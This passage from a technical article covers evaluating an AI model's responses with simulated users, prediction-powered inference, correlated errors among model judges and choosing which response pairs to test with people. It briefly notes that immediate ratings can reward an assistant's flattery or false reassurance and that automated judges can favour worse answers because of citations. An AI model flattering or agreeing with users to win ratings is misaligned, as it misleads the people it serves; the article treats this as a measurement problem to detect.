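1. The designer collects a large set of conversations in which the assistant could send either response, and simulates both responses in each.
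2. The designer randomly assigns a smaller group of real users from the same population to response A or B, and records their outcomes.
3. The simulator predicts the outcome for each of these people with the response they received, using only information from before that response.
4. For each response, the designer compares the average prediction for the large set with the average prediction for the people in the test. A difference suggests that the test happened to include unusually easy or difficult conversations.
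5. The designer adjusts the real average by a fraction $\lambda$ of that difference.

The estimate for response $a$ is

$$\hat V_{\mathrm{PP}}(a) = \bar Y_a + \lambda\left(\bar f_a^{\,\text{large set}} - \bar f_a^{\,\text{people}}\right)$$

where $\bar Y_a$ is the average real outcome and each $\bar f_a$ is an average prediction.

| Constructed example | Response A | Response B |
|---|---|---|
| Predicted success, large set | 0.70 | 0.72 |
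| Predicted success, people in the test | 0.74 | 0.70 |
| Real success, people in the test | 0.52 | 0.43 |
| Combined estimate, with $\lambda = 0.5$ | 0.50 | 0.44 |

The simulator alone would rank B first, and it greatly overestimates both success rates. Neither error carries over to the combined estimates, because the method subtracts one prediction from another for the same response, so the bias cancels on average even if it differs between responses. Judging by the predictions, the people who received A seem to have had slightly easier conversations than usual and those who received B slightly harder ones, so the adjustment reduces A's lead from 0.09 to 0.06.

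The designer estimates the best $\lambda$ from the people in the test. If the predictions are unrelated to real outcomes, $\lambda$ is close to zero and the result is close to that of an ordinary human study.

The saving depends on the correlation $\rho$ between predicted and real outcomes in individual conversations. Chen, Guo and Li (2026), in *Power Analysis for Prediction-Powered Inference*, show that with unlimited predictions,

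$$\frac{n_{\text{with predictions}}}{n_{\text{people only}}} \approx 1-\rho^2$$

A correlation of 0.5 reduces the required human sample by 25%, from 1,080 people per response to about 810. With only five simulated conversations for each human one, the reduction is 21%.

Current simulators may save less. SimulatorArena's best correlation for single conversations was 0.36, which would save about 13%. Even a perfect simulator can't predict chance events, which limits its correlation with real outcomes. If users' chances of success average 50% with a standard deviation of 25 percentage points, a simulator that predicted each user's chance exactly would have a correlation of only 0.5 with actual success or failure.

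A simulator can reduce the amount of human data needed even if it can't rank two replies to the same message. When different people receive A and B, it helps to predict which conversations are easy and which are hard. With correlations like GPT-5's in Landesberg's data (0.47 overall and 0.27 within prompts), a simulator would save 22% of the human data in a test with separate groups, but only 7% if the same raters compared both responses to each prompt.

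*Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (Gao, Sicilia and Shi, 2026) compares machine translation systems using language model scores and human ratings. Confidence intervals based only on the language model scores should have contained the true difference between systems 95% of the time, but did so about 30% of the time. Intervals that combined those scores with human ratings came close to 95% and were narrower than intervals from human ratings alone. In small samples, however, the standard test can too often report a difference when none exists. Gao, Sicilia and Shi offer a permutation test, which repeatedly reshuffles the data, as a more reliable alternative.

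Reported savings are mostly modest. *The price of debiasing automatic metrics in natural language evaluation* (Chaganty, Mussmann and Liang, 2018) reports cost reductions of only 7–13%, and *Efficient Randomized Experiments Using Foundation Models* (2025) reports samples up to 20% smaller. *Augmented Hypothesis Testing with Persona-Based LLM Simulations* (Benomar, Al Marjani and colleagues, 2026) is closer to user simulation. It used language models to predict individuals' ratings of films, jokes, music and books from their past ratings or listening, which reduced the number of people needed to compare two items by up to 30%. None of these studies compared an assistant's responses.

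Benomar and colleagues also tested a method that uses only the predicted order. It makes a result in the predicted direction easier to accept as significant and the opposite result harder. Suppose the designer divides the 5% risk of a false positive into 4% for the predicted direction and 1% for the other. The test of 0.50 against 0.44 then needs about 930 people per response if the prediction is right and 1,380 if it is wrong. On average, this reduces the number of people needed only if the simulator is right at least about two-thirds of the time. In the experiments, the method helped with films but could do harm with jokes, where the predictions were noisier.

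### When several simulators agree

A designer with no human data might compare several simulators. If they disagree about the order of two responses, at least one is wrong. Agreement is harder to interpret because the simulators may share errors. If each of three simulators orders 70% of pairs correctly, an order they all agree on is right 93% of the time when their errors are independent, but only 70% of the time when they always make the same errors.

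Language models' errors are far from independent. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, had ten model-based judges, built from five open-weight models with two prompts each, choose the better of two responses. Their errors had an average correlation of $\bar\rho = 0.21$. The effective number of independent judges is

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1+(n-1)\bar\rho}$$

so the ten judges counted as about 3.5. GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 come from three different companies and were each right 91–93% of the time, but their errors had a correlation of 0.56. Together they counted as 1.4 judges, and any number of further judges with the same correlation could not raise the figure above 1.8. Changing the prompt style did not make errors more independent on this dataset.

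In the constructed margin test, if the average margin stayed at 0.06, averaging three simulators whose biases have a correlation of 0.56 would raise the chance of a correct order from 79% to 83%. If their biases were independent, the chance would rise to 92%.

Research on other tasks has found similar patterns. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found an average correlation of 0.77 between the forecasting errors of three models, compared with a typical 0.1 to 0.3 for people. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that errors were more alike among accurate models and among models from the same developer. Judges and forecasters are not user simulators, but the two simulators in *EIBench* also agreed with each other more than with people.

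Changing what the simulator assumes about users can be more informative. *Selection of the Most Probable Best* (2022) finds the best option under each plausible set of assumptions, then picks the option most likely to be the best. In the earlier constructed example with a missing detail, asking for the detail is better only if it raises the share of users who supply it by more than 10 percentage points. If increases of 5, 15, 25, 35 and 45 points are equally plausible, asking is better in four of the five cases.

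A more cautious rule is to pick the option with the best worst case. Asking succeeds 42.5% of the time in its worst case and answering at once succeeds 45% of the time, so this rule means answering at once. That prevents a possible loss of 2.5 percentage points but gives up a possible gain of 17.5.

### When the margin is too small

A 79% chance of a correct order may be good enough if mistakes do little harm. In the constructed margin test, the favoured response's real lead averages 0.04, with a standard deviation of 0.05. Choosing that response gives an average regret of 0.006, because wrong choices tend to occur when the responses are similar. A human test that always identified the better response would therefore add an average of only 6 successes per 1,000 conversations. If the test costs $12,000 and each extra success is worth $1, it pays for itself only if the choice affects at least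 2 million conversations.

This calculation leaves out any serious harm that the outcome doesn't measure, which the designer has to check separately.

The designer can also decide in advance how large a loss is acceptable. *Sequential Bayesian Risk Set Inference for Robust Discrete Optimization via Simulation* (2021) uses such a limit to choose among options when the simulator's inputs are uncertain. If the limit is 0.03, the favoured response in the constructed case has only an 8% chance of being worse than the other by more than that. This probability has to include uncertainty about bias as well as rollout noise. *Distributionally Robust Selection of the Best* (2019) cites evidence that procedures for finding the best option when its lead is large enough can fail if the simulator's inputs are uncertain.

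If the chance of a serious mistake is acceptably low but the better response is still unclear, the designer can treat the two as tied and choose on other grounds, such as which is shorter, cheaper or easier for the user to correct. If neither could do serious harm, the assistant can also send one at random and record what happens. The user loses little from a random choice when the responses are nearly equal, and the result adds a pair to the record of the simulator's errors.

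When a simulator rates two responses equally, the tie can mean that they are equally good, that the difference is too small to matter, or that the simulator no longer detects real differences. In *Debiasing as a Measurement Intervention* (2026), stronger instructions to ignore citations stopped automated judges from preferring worse answers because of their citations. But some of these instructions also made the judges rate answers as tied when people had confirmed a moderate difference in quality.

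### Pairs that most need a human check

Tests with real users are most valuable when simulated users are known to behave differently from them in ways that affect one response more than the other.

| Pair | What could reverse the order | What to measure with people |
|---|---|---|
| Asking or answering at once | Simulated users volunteer details too readily, or answer questions too fully | How many users supply the missing detail after each response, and how many leave |
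| Challenging or agreeing | Simulated users react to whether a claim is true instead of whether the assistant agrees with them | Pushback and final beliefs, separately for users who were right and wrong |
| Pleasing now or helping later | Immediate ratings reward flattery or false reassurance | The later outcome, such as whether the problem was solved or how users feel weeks later |

Measuring the behaviour in doubt can require far fewer users than measuring the final outcome. In the example with the missing detail, asking raises the share of real users who supply it from 30% to 70%, and about 37 users per response are enough to show, with 80% power, that the increase exceeds the necessary 10 points. Showing that asking raises success from 45% to 60% takes about 170 per response. The smaller test relies on the other figures in the example, such as how much the detail improves success. *Optimizing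 Input Data Collection for Ranking and Selection* (2025) studies a similar trade-off between collecting more data about a simulator's inputs and running more simulations.

A test of challenges needs enough users who are right and enough who are wrong. At the pushback rates in Huang's WildChat comparison, detecting the difference between challenging and agreeing takes about 70 people per response when the user is right and about 410 when the user is wrong.

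When the benefit comes later, the designer has to follow some participants until it can appear. If participants join over several weeks, final outcomes arrive first for those who joined earliest. The designer can then apply prediction-powered inference using everyone's early reactions instead of simulated outcomes, if early and late participants are similar. Random assignment still matters. *Evaluating for the long term* describes a 21-month experiment on how many advertisements the music service Pandora should play, in which methods that did not rely on randomisation sometimes got the direction of the long-term effect wrong.
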